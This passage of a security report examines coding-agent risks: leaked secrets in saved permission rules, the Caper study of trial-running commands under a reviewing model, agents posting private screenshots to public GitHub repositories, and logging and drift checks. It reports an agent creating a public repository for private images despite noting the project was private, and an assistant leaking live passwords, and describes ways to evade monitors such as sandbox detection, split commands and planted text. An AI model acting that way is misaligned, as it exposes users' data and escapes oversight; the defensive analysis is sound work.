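| Clean-up | The developer deletes the file and pushes again | Exposure continues, because the key is still in the history |

The folder wasn't a repository when Claude Code wrote the file, so the global ignore list didn't cover it. Anyone who downloads the committed project gets both the key and the allow rule. Their own copy of Claude Code may apply the rule, which would spread the drift.

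Removing the rule ends the drift but leaves the published key usable. Replacing the key makes the published copy useless, but the old rule no longer matches the command, so Claude Code prompts the developer again. Another click on "don't ask again" then saves the new key in the same file. The script should instead read the key from a keyring or a protected file, so that the key never appears in the command.

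When secrets have actually leaked, Apiiro recommends searching both settings files, including deleted versions in the history, and replacing every secret that was ever in them. Developers should then stop tracking the local file and add it to the repository's own `.gitignore`, which also protects colleagues and other machines. A developer's global ignore list doesn't.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, acknowledged in a reply on the forum Hacker News on 7 November that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands. Cherny said the team was considering options, including basic secret scanning and having auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, catch the problem. Cherny announced no fix or date, and IT Post reported none as of 8 November.

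Cherny also defended the existing design, saying that Claude Code adds the file to the ignore list and that people had created or committed the public copies by hand. This is partly fair, since the ignore list ordinarily works. But Apiiro traced commits in 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. The developers may have told the agent to commit everything, but "by hand" is still a poor description of commits the agent helped make, and the agent could have checked what it was adding.

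Cherny recommended turning on GitHub's secret scanning. That will catch some leaks, but Apiiro's test of two other popular scanners suggests it won't catch all. Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Neither flagged 215, so running both would have caught about 81%. Scanners are good at recognising the fixed format of a provider's key, but they can miss a password that someone made up because it looks like any other word in a command.

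The other recommendation was to use auto mode instead of permission rules. Without saved rules, there would be no list of approved commands to leak. But auto mode relies on the second model to judge commands, so its safety depends on how well a model can do that.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure while arguing that asking a person about every command doesn't scale. It also cites approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because there are so many.

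The 93% approval rate is consistent with both that explanation and careful review. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five harmful commands. Users who approve 93% of the prompts reject 70, which could include all five harmful commands or none. To measure fatigue, Anthropic would need to know how often users approve commands they should reject, and whether they do so more often late in a long session.

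The figure also leaves out commands that never trigger a prompt because a saved rule already allows them. Developers who find prompts most tiresome probably save the most rules, so the figure likely underrepresents them. Claude Code now starts many sessions in auto mode, as described earlier, so the approval rate covers a shrinking share of its decisions. For the same reason, a high rate of auto mode use wouldn't show that developers chose it.

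In auto mode, Claude Code lets file reads and edits inside the project proceed. Shell commands that its built-in rules don't settle go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. This keeps text planted in a web page or log from reaching the classifier, but it also excludes much of what the agent has learned about the project. According to Anthropic, the classifier misses 17% of real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

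### Why the text of a command can mislead

Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes a routine command, `make clean && make`. The project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, determines what `clean` deletes. That could be only the `build` folder in one project, but the source code and the whole version history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which it will delete.

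A stricter reviewer doesn't solve this, because blocking the command would also stop every harmless build. The reviewer needs to know what the command will do in this project. Reading the Makefile would help, but the Makefile may call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that nobody can easily read.

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command on trial and judges the result. The agent works inside a container, and for each shell command Caper does the following:

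1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command with the network off, records what the command does, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of the effects.
4. A separate language model compares those effects with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

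An allowed command therefore runs only once. After a block, the agent can try a safer way to do the same job.

The report has to be short because a raw recording is mostly noise, such as a program loading its own libraries. Caper keeps changes to files, attempted network connections, output, and reads of protected files such as those that store passwords. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. If a program reads a file and then tries to send something, the report links the two. Caper gives the type of any secret it detects in the output but leaves out the value, so the report doesn't contain another copy of the secret.

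In one test, a script called `check-deps.py` looked like an ordinary dependency check. The report showed that it had read the `.env` file and tried to connect to three outside addresses. The reviewing model blocked it because a dependency check doesn't need to do either of those things.

### The tasks and comparisons

The researchers used two sets of tasks. SABER, an existing benchmark, provided 682 tasks in which an agent can cause harm while working on a software project, for example by leaking a password or deleting data. In 275 tasks, someone has planted instructions in the project. In another 174, the user makes a reasonable request that the agent could carry out badly. In the remaining 233, the user asks for something that the state of the project makes dangerous.

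The second set, YoloFS-Ext, tests how systems handle harm hidden inside tools. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the agent is asked to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code. A system that blocks the command in the safe version has made a mistake.

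They compared Caper with a rule-based checker called CARE, three models trained to judge safety, Claude Code's auto mode, and YoloFS, which shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it undo them. They also ran the agent without any approval step. All results in the table use GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

| System | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
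|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three safety models | 16.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0.0–15.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison with auto mode is Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same surrounding program, agent and reviewing model. The difference between them on YoloFS-Ext is far too large to be due to chance. On SABER it is smaller, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

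These failure rates don't describe auto mode as customers use it, because the researchers set its classifier to GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Caper used, and ran a GLM agent instead of Claude. Otherwise, a better model could have explained the result. The experiment therefore tests what information the reviewer gets more than it tests either product. The setup also helps explain why auto mode did so much worse on hidden harm than Anthropic's 17% miss rate might suggest. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, the same share as in the safe twins.

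Blocking more commands didn't always reduce harm. TS-Guard, one of the safety models, blocked 38.9% of all commands on YoloFS-Ext, yet 94.1% of the dangerous tasks there ended in harm, more than with no approval. It mostly blocked the wrong commands, possibly including some the agent would have used to inspect the tool first.

### What observing the effects adds

Caper's reviewing model could have succeeded simply because it was a good model. To check this, the researchers gave the same model only the conversation and the command, without the report of effects. Harm on YoloFS-Ext rose from 7.8% to 17.6%, and the share of safe twins it blocked rose from 1.0% to 61.8%.

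In another test, the model read the scripts and predicted their effects. Harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below the rate with observed effects, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, enough that developers would quickly turn it off. It blocked every safe twin among the compiled programs, which it couldn't read.

A good report didn't fully compensate for a less capable reviewer model. It cut blocked safe twins from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report apparently made the model more likely to approve commands without making it much better at spotting damage.

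The timing of the review matters too. YoloFS also observes file changes, but it lets the agent that caused them decide whether to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the other 36. On SABER, slightly more harm remained with YoloFS than with no approval, and the researchers point out that an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

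Blocking a command also gave the agent a chance to finish the job safely. In one task, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. With Caper, the agent completed 60.8% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks without harm, compared with 17.6% when it ran without an approval step.

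Caper appears to disrupt ordinary work more on SABER. There, safe completions fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6% with Caper, while safe refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Tasks in which the agent neither caused harm nor reached a safe outcome rose from about 14% to 26%. Much of the harm that Caper prevented thus became unfinished work, which is usually a good trade but one that a developer would notice.

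Caper also blocked at least one command in 78.8% of SABER tasks, though only about 20% ended in harm without any approval. Some of those blocks must have been justified, because every SABER task contains a danger. But SABER has no safe twins, so the number of mistaken blocks is unknown. The 1.0% rate of false blocks comes from one blocked twin out of 102, all built from 13 small projects. False blocks are likely to be more common in a large project with unusual build tools.

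### Costs and what Caper must trust

Caper's reviewing model took a median of 3.2 seconds per command. The trial run added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. With about ten reviews per SABER task, approval adds roughly 40 seconds, which matters little if the agent works alone and more if a developer is watching. Model use cost 1.9 cents per task with approval and 0.6 cents without it. The increase looks large partly because the agent was cheap to run.

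The method depends on the container, the snapshots and the reviewing model. The container matters most because Caper runs a suspicious command before anyone has judged it, so a command that can escape the container can do harm during the trial run. Restoring a snapshot also can't undo anything that happened outside the container, such as a message sent or a change to a remote database, so the researchers turned the network off. A company that wants to use Caper for deployments or cloud work would need a stand-in that records requests and returns dummy answers, and a program may behave differently when it receives them.

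Caper observes only one run. Malware can check whether it is in a sandbox and do no harm there, or wait until a later date to act. An attacker could also split a harmful change across several commands that each look innocent, like the divided tickets in MOSAIC-Bench. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but didn't test them, so their results apply to attacks that don't try to evade Caper.

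An attacker could also mislead the reviewing model by planting text in the changed files or in the results of earlier tool calls. Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer receives shortened versions of those results. The researchers tell the model to treat all this material as evidence and never as instructions, but they didn't test how well that works against an attack aimed at the reviewer.

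Caper checks only shell commands, so it doesn't run a trial of the agent's direct file edits. It wouldn't have stopped Claude Code from saving the key in the shop example, because Claude Code itself writes that file. But Caper could make the saved rule unnecessary, because it reviews every command each time. If someone had changed `check-orders.sh` since the first approval, the next review would be based on what the new version did.

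### Codex's automatic reviewer

Codex's `approvals_reviewer` setting determines whether approval requests go to the developer or to the second agent mentioned earlier. That agent looks for attempts to send out data, search for credentials, cause lasting damage to security or take destructive actions. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. OpenAI says the action doesn't run if the review fails or takes too long.

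The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as a request to leave the sandbox, a blocked network connection, or a call to a connected app that would change something. A command that stays inside the sandbox runs without review. Wu and colleagues left the reviewer out of their comparison because it would never have checked the actions that caused most of the harm in their tasks. A fair test would have required a different sandbox policy.

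In the Makefile example, Codex's usual sandbox would let `make clean` delete the source code without review, because the code is in the workspace. The developer could recover everything up to the last commit from the protected `.git` folder, but could still lose an hour of uncommitted work.

| Control | When it decides | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved rule in Claude Code | Once, when the developer approves the first command | A change to the script that the command runs |
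| Claude Code auto mode | Before a shell command runs | Harm hidden in code that the command calls |
| Codex automatic reviewer | Before an action that needs approval | Harm inside the sandbox |
| Caper | After a trial run, before the changes become permanent | Delayed or disguised harm, and tools other than the shell |

Codex's approach uses fewer resources because it relies on the sandbox for most commands and reviews only the exceptions. It also covers calls to connected apps, which Caper doesn't. It suits a project where the main worry is stolen data and the developer commits often. Caper's trial run is more useful where the workspace contains something hard to replace, such as a local database. A company could use both, with trial runs inside the sandbox and Codex's reviewer for requests to act outside it.

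A session's security posture also depends on who or what reviews its approval requests. Two Codex sessions can have the same sandbox mode and approval policy while one sends requests to the developer and the other sends them to a model. Administrators can restrict which reviewers developers may choose, and a check for drift should compare the reviewer setting along with the others.

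## Internal screenshots that coding agents posted publicly

A coding agent can publish sensitive material while doing what its developer asked, even when no intruder or malicious bug report is involved. On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow reported that agents had put more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations. Glow's *PixelLeak* doesn't name the organisations but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI lab and a Fortune 500 travel company.

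### How the images became public

When developers change how a screen looks, reviewers usually want to see it before and after. On GitHub, these screenshots go in the pull request, the page where colleagues review a proposed change. A person can drag an image onto that page in a browser, but agents usually work through GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, which could add only text until 1 September 2026. Developers had been asking GitHub to let `gh` add images since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026).

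Glow reproduced the problem in its lab with Claude Code and the model Opus 5. The agent's task was to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and show the result. It went as follows:

1. The agent changed the colour and produced two screenshots, but had no way to attach them from the command line.
2. It considered storing them in the private repository. It concluded that reviewers would see broken images, because GitHub fetches the pictures in a pull request without logging in. It also had to keep everything except `index.html` out of the repository.
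3. It created a second repository, this time a public one, and put the screenshots there for the reviewers.

The agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the project was private. It treated this as a display problem and solved it by putting the images where anyone could view them without logging in. Reviewers would have seen an ordinary pull request with two images that loaded correctly.

Glow told The Hacker News that the real cases involved several AI models, but it hasn't named the models or the agents. The lab test therefore isn't evidence that Claude Code caused more of the leaks than its competitors.

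In about a third of the organisations, at least one developer used gitshot, an open-source program that uploads screenshots with one command. If the user is logged in to `gh` and hasn't chosen another host, gitshot creates a public repository in the user's account and puts the images there. Without a `gh` login, it sends them to a free file host outside GitHub. vipulgupta2048's documentation for gitshot warns users not to upload credentials, internal dashboards or private data.

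The developer may never see that warning, because the same documentation offers gitshot as a skill for more than 40 agents, so that an agent can use it whenever someone asks for a screenshot. Glow says that at several large organisations, the agent found the tool on its own.

### What the images showed

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent publicly posted screenshots that contained a utility company's billing records. Screenshots from a financial services firm showed its console for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client. Two screen recordings showed a walkthrough of that console.

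The billing screenshots were so damaging because the agent tested the screen with real customer records. If the test system had contained invented customers, the same mistake would have revealed only the screen's design. Using invented data is therefore a useful control, though screenshots can still reveal unreleased features.

Several engineers' agents at a software company started using the workaround in early July, and within a week more than a dozen agents had saved it as a skill for every development ticket. The agents uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were still weeks or months from release.

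### Whether any setting had changed

The leak didn't require drift in the sandbox or approval settings. To post the screenshots, the agent had to read them, run `gh` and connect to GitHub, and it needed the same access to open the pull request. A network allowlist that permits private work on GitHub normally permits public repositories there too. Nothing in Glow's description of the cases suggests that the settings had changed, but Glow doesn't say what they were, even for its lab test, so some of the organisations may also have had drift.

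The command that created the repository might have run because the developer approved it, because a saved rule allowed it, or because the agent was working without permission prompts. The last two would be drift if the organisation's policy forbade them. If the policy allowed them, comparing actual settings with expected ones would have found no drift, even though the images were public.

This is therefore a case of exposure, and any fault in the settings was in the policy itself. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, argues that the agent "broke no rule it had been given". That is plausible, although Heaton can't know what instructions each organisation had written. Many companies forbid employees to publish customer data, but that rule doesn't restrict an agent until someone builds it into the agent's permissions.

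A company can look for this kind of gap by testing outcomes as well as settings. It could give an agent Glow's Minesweeper task in a test account with the approved settings and check where the screenshots end up. If they become public, the policy needs to change even though the configuration follows it.

The software company's skill is harder to classify. A skill changes what an agent tries to do but not what the sandbox or approval policy permits, so it isn't drift as defined here. A check limited to settings would have missed it, but comparing the installed skills with a reviewed list would have found it, possibly within days.

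### Model judgement, a missing feature or excess access

The lab agent's model showed poor judgement when it wrongly called a public repository "the only way" to meet its requirements. It could have left the screenshots on the developer's disk and asked the developer to drag them into the pull request, or given reviewers a link to a page that requires a login, the method in Ellipsis' *Attach agent screenshots to pull requests*.

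Developers can also show the pictures privately inside the pull request. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an add-on for `gh`, stores images in the private repository and displays them to logged-in users with access. Another add-on, drogers0's *gh-image*, uploads images the way the website does, but to do so it reads the developer's GitHub login cookie from the browser. Infostealers take the same cookies, so a company might reasonably block *gh-image*.

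If judgement is the main cause, the remedy is a better model, clearer instructions or a second model that reviews what the agent publishes. A better model may not be enough, though, because several models made the same choice. A researcher interviewed by LeadDev says models may grasp broad organisational boundaries but struggle with finer distinctions about which role may see what. The screenshot cases are worse, because the agents crossed the line between private and public, which is one of the broadest boundaries. The researcher's conclusion that companies can't rely on the model alone fits these cases well.

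One explanation is that the agents published the images because GitHub gave them no proper way to attach images to a pull request. GitHub (2026) added one on 1 September with version 2.99.0 of `gh`, which can upload images and videos directly. The release came eight days before Glow began notifying organisations, so those notices can't have prompted it.

Updating `gh` takes little effort and removes the usual reason for the workaround. However, the new feature requires write access to the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies host themselves. Some automated logins also had trouble with it. Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix on 23 October to the check that decides which of these logins can attach files. Even after the update, an agent may keep following an old skill that includes instructions to use a public repository.

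The missing feature explains why the agents needed another route but not why they chose a public one. Other obstacles can lead to leaks that no update to `gh` would prevent. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the computer's variables and leaked live passwords.

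The agent only needed to open a pull request in one repository, but its GitHub login also let it create public repositories. A token limited to that one repository would have stopped the agent from publishing images elsewhere on GitHub, whichever model it used and whatever feature was missing. Blocking uploads to outside file hosts would also require network limits.

This remedy may conflict with GitHub's fix. GitHub says image uploads work with the login that `gh` normally sets up or with a classic personal access token. It doesn't mention fine-grained tokens, which developers can restrict to chosen repositories. A company that gives its agents fine-grained tokens should check whether they can still attach images. If they can't, they will face the original obstacle again.

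Heaton recommends that a person approve every step that makes something public, such as creating a public repository or pushing to a personal account. Glow similarly advises security teams to configure agents so that they can't work unattended, as Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports. How well this works depends on what the approval prompt shows. A developer has a fair chance of noticing a request to create a public repository. But here is a typical gitshot command from its documentation:

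```
gitshot before.png after.png --pr 42
```

Like `make clean` in the earlier example, this command can do something that isn't visible in its text, in this case create a public repository. A developer who had asked for before-and-after pictures would probably approve it, and a rule against commands that begin with `gh repo create` wouldn't match it.

Each explanation probably applies to many of the cases, and fixing any one cause would have prevented a good share of them. Limiting access is the best place to start because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the next obstacle or on the model handling it sensibly.

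### How reliable the count is

Glow sells software that it says can stop agents from taking actions like these, so it benefits from a high image count. It hasn't published how it found or counted the images. There is better evidence for how the images became public. According to Heaton, The Hacker News counted roughly 130 public repositories that gitshot had made and checked the tool's code, which makes uploads public by default.

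That check covers only the gitshot cases, and some of those repositories may contain harmless pictures from open-source projects. The numbers for the other two-thirds or so of the organisations depend on Glow alone.

Glow's figures also vary slightly between versions. Its article gives more than 900 repositories, but the short description for search engines gives more than 1,000. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives a more exact number of organisations in its title. One of Glow's headings attributes a third of the exposures to gitshot, but the text below it reports that a third of the organisations had developers running the tool. These claims differ because an organisation that used gitshot could have leaked one image or hundreds.

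It is also unclear how Glow knew that agents had posted the images. An outsider can open a public repository but normally can't see the private pull request or the developer's prompt. Commits sometimes list an agent as co-author, but Glow hasn't said whether it relied on this. It says every case it investigated began with a developer asking an agent to demonstrate a visual change, but it doesn't say how many of the 900 repositories it investigated that closely. People can also run gitshot or create public image repositories by hand, so they may have posted some of the 13,000 images themselves.

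Linking images to employers must also have been difficult, because in 93% of cases the images were in a repository that an employee had created under a personal username. Glow would have missed developers whose accounts and screenshots gave no clue to where they worked.

Other leaks wouldn't appear in a search of GitHub. ClawKit describes a skill that puts pull request screenshots on a public image host, where free uploads expire after seven days. A later search would find nothing, although somebody could have copied the images first. Glow hasn't said whether anyone other than its own researchers downloaded the images it found.

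The count also doesn't give a failure rate, which would require the total number of times developers asked agents for screenshots, including the times when an agent asked for help or used a private method. The average of about 43 images per organisation isn't very informative either, because the software company alone posted more than a thousand.

### Finding and removing the images

The manufacturer's billing screenshots were still public when Glow contacted the company. The manufacturer's security team had missed them because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. Glow didn't name the affected organisations, so outsiders can't check how many have since removed their images.

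Glow recommends starting by checking the personal accounts of everyone who has committed code to the company's private repositories, including people who have left. The search should cover releases, which are downloadable packages attached to a repository, because images stored there don't appear in the repository's file list. Ordinary secret scanners don't help much because they search text, so they can find a password in a published settings file but not one in a screenshot.

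The company usually can't delete anything from a personal account, so it has to ask the employee or former employee to do it. It should also replace any password or key that is readable in an image. It can't replace a customer's billing records in the same way, and it may have to tell the customer that they were public.

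## What Codex and Claude Code event logs record

To catch an agent posting screenshots to a public repository, a company needs a record of what agents do on developers' laptops. Endpoint monitoring provides part of that record, but OpenAI points out that it mostly shows what happened, and the security team still has to work out why Codex did it and what the user wanted.

Agent logs can supplement endpoint monitoring with the user's request, the tool call that followed, and who or what approved it. At OpenAI, when endpoint monitoring flags unusual Codex activity, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs for the request, approvals, results and any blocked connections, then gives its analysis to the security team.

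Codex and Claude Code can both export their logs through OpenTelemetry (OTel), an open standard for sending records from software to a collector, which is a program that receives and forwards them. This export is off by default in both products.

### The main events

Each entry in the log is called an event. The table gives the default contents of the most useful ones once export is on.

| Moment | Codex | Claude Code |
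|---|---|---|
| A session starts | `codex.conversation_starts`: model, reasoning settings, sandbox mode and approval policy | `managed_settings_resolved`: where the company's managed settings came from, but not the settings |
| The user sends a request | `codex.user_prompt`: length only | `user_prompt`: length only |
| Someone or something decides on a tool call | `codex.tool_decision`: the decision, and whether it came from the user or the configuration | `tool_decision`: the decision and one of six sources for it |
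| A tool finishes | `codex.tool_result`: duration, success, arguments and a snippet of the output | `tool_result`: duration, success, and the size of the input and output |
| The agent calls the model | `codex.api_request`: attempt number, status and duration | `api_request`: model, cost, tokens and duration |

Codex and Claude Code differ most in how they record a finished tool call. Codex's event includes the command and at least some of its output, while Claude Code's gives only the sizes of each. *OpenTelemetry events*, by the developer vishnu-oai, listed both Codex fields when OpenAI added the feature in September 2025. OpenAI records this content deliberately because its own security staff rely on the logs, a use that *feat(otel): safe tracing* (owenlin0, 2026) describes as "intentionally content-rich".

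Claude Code also records sign-ins, connections to MCP servers, plugins and the use of skills. The skill event might have helped the software company whose agents saved the screenshot workaround as a skill. But by default, the event gives every custom skill the same placeholder name, so the company would have seen a sudden rise in skill use but not which skill caused it.

Anthropic attaches the developer's email address to each event if the developer signed in with a Claude account. If Claude Code uses a plain API key, the log identifies only the installation and the session. An email address shows only whose account the agent was using, so an intruder who takes over a developer's session appears in the log as that developer.

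### A password in a tool's output

Here is an invented session. A developer asks Codex, "The app can't connect to the test database. Please fix it." Codex prints the database configuration file to find the problem, and the file contains a password. Export is on and prompt logging is off, so the collector receives events like these, simplified here:

```
codex.user_prompt    prompt_length=58  prompt=[REDACTED]
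codex.tool_decision  decision=approved  source=config
codex.tool_result    arguments="cat config/database.yml"  success=true
                     output="host: db.test  user: app  password: FAKE-DB-PASS-1234"
```

Codex hid the user's request, which contained nothing secret, but exported a snippet of the tool's output that included the password. Anyone who can search the monitoring system can now find it. The `log_user_prompt` setting controls only the text of the user's request, so it has no effect on what a tool prints. If the file had been longer, the snippet might have ended before the password, but a company can't rely on that.

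By default, Claude Code wouldn't export the password in this session. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes several settings that add content, and an administrator might turn them on to get a more useful log.

| Setting | What it adds | Would it export the password? |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | The user's requests and, unless another setting prevents it, Claude's replies | Only if the user or Claude writes it |
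| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands and other tool arguments | Not when the agent prints the file, but yes if a later command contains it |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, with tracing on | File contents and command output | Yes |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The whole conversation, with every request to the model | Yes, repeatedly, unless a length limit cuts it off |

An agent repairing a database connection may well test it with a command that includes the password. When the tool details setting is on, Claude Code exports the full command. Anthropic therefore advises companies to turn it on only if they have approved their collector to store such content.

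The tracing mentioned in the table is a separate OTel feature that records how long each step of a request takes. These timing records are called traces in OTel, but in this threat model "traces" means the stored session records. In Codex, anyone who turned on tracing could once export prompts and tool output by accident. OpenAI removed that content from the timing records in March 2026 but left it in the logs.

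The two products therefore record sensitive content in different places. Codex includes tool output in its logs but not in its timing records, while Claude Code leaves it out of ordinary events but can add it to timing records. An administrator used to one product could easily protect the wrong stream in the other.

Leaving out tool output also makes incidents harder to investigate. If the configuration file had contained a planted instruction, the Codex log might include the text that misled the agent. Claude Code's default log would show only the size of what the agent read and the strange action that followed.

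### Finding drift in session-start events

A company can use Codex's session-start event to check sandbox and approval settings automatically. Suppose it permits `read-only` and `workspace-write` on laptops and requires the `on-request` approval policy. These are five invented machines on one morning.

| Machine | Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's laptop | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | No drift |
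| Ben's laptop | `danger-full-access` | `never` | Drift in both settings |
| Chen's laptop | `workspace-write` | `never` | Drift in the approval policy |
| Build server | `read-only` | `never` | Drift only if the company wrongly applies its laptop policy |
| Dana's laptop | No event | No event | Unknown |

Ben's laptop is the most urgent case, because the agent has no sandbox and never asks for approval. Chen's still has a sandbox, so the agent can't do as much damage. The build server runs an unattended job, so `never` is a sensible approval setting there. Codex attaches an environment label to every event, which can help the company apply the right policy to each machine.

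Dana may not have used Codex that morning. But if endpoint monitoring shows Codex running on the laptop and no session-start event arrives, someone should find out why.

This check covers only the settings in the event, as they were when the session started. The laptop in the earlier comparison, which had its network proxy off and let the agent run any Python program outside the sandbox, would pass it. According to mcgrew-oai (2026), the proxy reports its decisions as `codex.network_proxy.policy_decision` events. If endpoint monitoring shows Codex's commands connecting to the internet but none of these events arrive, the proxy may be off.

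For Claude Code, administrators can instead have the `managed_settings_resolved` event include a digest, a short fingerprint computed from all the managed settings. Machines with the same digest have the same managed policy, so the company can look for machines with a different one. The option that adds the digest also exports the settings themselves. Claude Code hides free text in them, such as commands and web addresses, but leaves most on/off values, numbers and fixed options readable. The event fires again if the managed settings change during a session, and it records when a policy stops Claude Code from starting.

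The digest wouldn't have caught the laptop in the payments company example, which had the right policy but lacked a package that the sandbox needed. It also leaves out the permissions that developers save for themselves. A company can find those in `tool_decision` events, which have the source `user_permanent` when a developer chooses "don't ask again". In an interactive session, later commands that match the saved rule have the source `config`, as do commands that the company's policy allows. The log therefore shows when the drift began, but not which later commands were allowed by the saved rule rather than the company's policy.

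The `permission_mode_changed` event records when a developer switches permission modes during a session. A switch to `bypassPermissions`, which turns off most permission prompts, is a good candidate for an alert.

### Logs that never arrive

OpenAI warns that Codex's command-line version can't send logs to the collector when network access is off. Network access is off by default, so a company could turn on log export and receive no logs from the sessions that follow its policy most closely.

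Missing logs can badly distort a count of drift. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 laptops keep the network off and send no logs, while the other ten run with full access and send logs as normal. Every session the security team sees will show drift, although 90% of the laptops follow the policy.

OpenAI suggests allowing network access to the collector's address. With the network proxy on, the allowlist can contain only that address, which keeps most of the protection. OpenAI's own configuration sends the logs to an address on the developer's machine, where another program can forward them.

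The collector also needs protection from false records. OpenAI's sample configuration reads the collector's token from an environment variable, and the commands Codex runs inherit its environment variables by default. A malicious command that can reach the collector might therefore use the token to send false events. Claude Code doesn't pass its OTel variables to the programs it starts.

A project's settings files can also turn off Claude Code's export of events, unless an administrator has fixed that setting, though they can't turn export on or choose where the records go. Someone attacking developers through a public repository could include a settings file that turns off event export. Companies should therefore fix the choice of exporter in managed settings, as well as the collector's address.

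### Elastic's monitoring pipeline

Elastic, which sells search and security software, monitors its employees' use of Claude Code and of Cowork, an agent in the Claude desktop app that can search the web and use services such as Slack. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes the setup. Each laptop sends its events to a gateway, which checks a token, labels each event with the product it came from, and writes it to Elastic's database. Managed settings turn the export on, and employees can't override them.

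Niemi lists five kinds of event: model requests, tool results, approval decisions, user prompts and errors. Anthropic's October 2026 documentation for Claude Code describes more than 20, so a company that copies Elastic's design should also collect the newer events about settings and permission modes.

Claude Code leaves prompt text and tool details out of its logs by default, but Elastic turned both on. Cowork includes both by default. A company that keeps Claude Code at its defaults to avoid logging prompts could therefore still collect every prompt its staff type into Cowork.

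Elastic can match agent events with endpoint records by time and machine, which is the most useful part of the design. In the gitshot cases, an agent log with tool details would have contained the harmless-looking upload command, and the endpoint record could have shown what that command started and where it connected.

Investigators can also reconstruct a session from its events. Niemi suggests ordering them by a counter that Claude Code adds to each event. Anthropic warns that the counter can restart when someone resumes a session, so it is safer to sort by time and use the counter only to order events with the same time.

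Elastic also had to deal with the network limits of Cowork's sandbox. If the gateway's address isn't on the sandbox's list of permitted destinations, the export fails silently.

The providers keep separate records that don't depend on export from the laptop. OpenAI's *Governance and Observability* describes an interface that lets companies download detailed Codex activity logs. Elastic's software can import these logs, including prompts, responses and tool calls. A company can use the providers' records to find sessions missing from its own logs, although they won't include work that employees do through personal accounts. The providers' records are also another place where a password might be stored.

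Niemi describes what Elastic wants to detect but gives no figures for incidents found or false alarms. The article is good evidence that a company can build such a system, but weaker evidence of how much the system would catch.

### One Mac with two plausible explanations

In July 2026, Elastic investigated a developer's Mac that had been producing alerts for several days. On 20 July, its security software flagged VPN and tunnel programs. A tunnel gives a service on the laptop a public web address without opening the firewall. The next day, a Python script contacted an outside server.

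The most serious activity came on 23 July. Claude Code was running with an option that let it work with fewer permission prompts, and shells under it did the following:

- They repeatedly tried a login page at an address from a free tunnel service, then signed in and fetched figures on spending and advertising.
- They opened another tunnel that published a service on the Mac.
- They installed background jobs to keep the tunnels running after a logout or restart.
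- They checked whether related programs were still running.

This looks like an attack because malware often contacts a server repeatedly until it gets an answer, and intruders install background jobs to keep their access. Some of the status messages were in Russian, which might make an analyst more suspicious.

The activity also fits a developer who had built a small advertising dashboard and wanted to use it away from the office. The repeated requests could have been a check that the page was working, and the background jobs would have kept it available. Developers and criminals both use free tunnel services, so the bad reputation of those addresses didn't help much to tell the two apart.

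Elastic couldn't decide between these explanations. It recommends keeping such alerts at high severity and recording both possibilities, which is sensible because the activity put an administration page on the public internet even if it was innocent. Analysts who closed the alerts because the activity came from a trusted agent would have missed that danger too.

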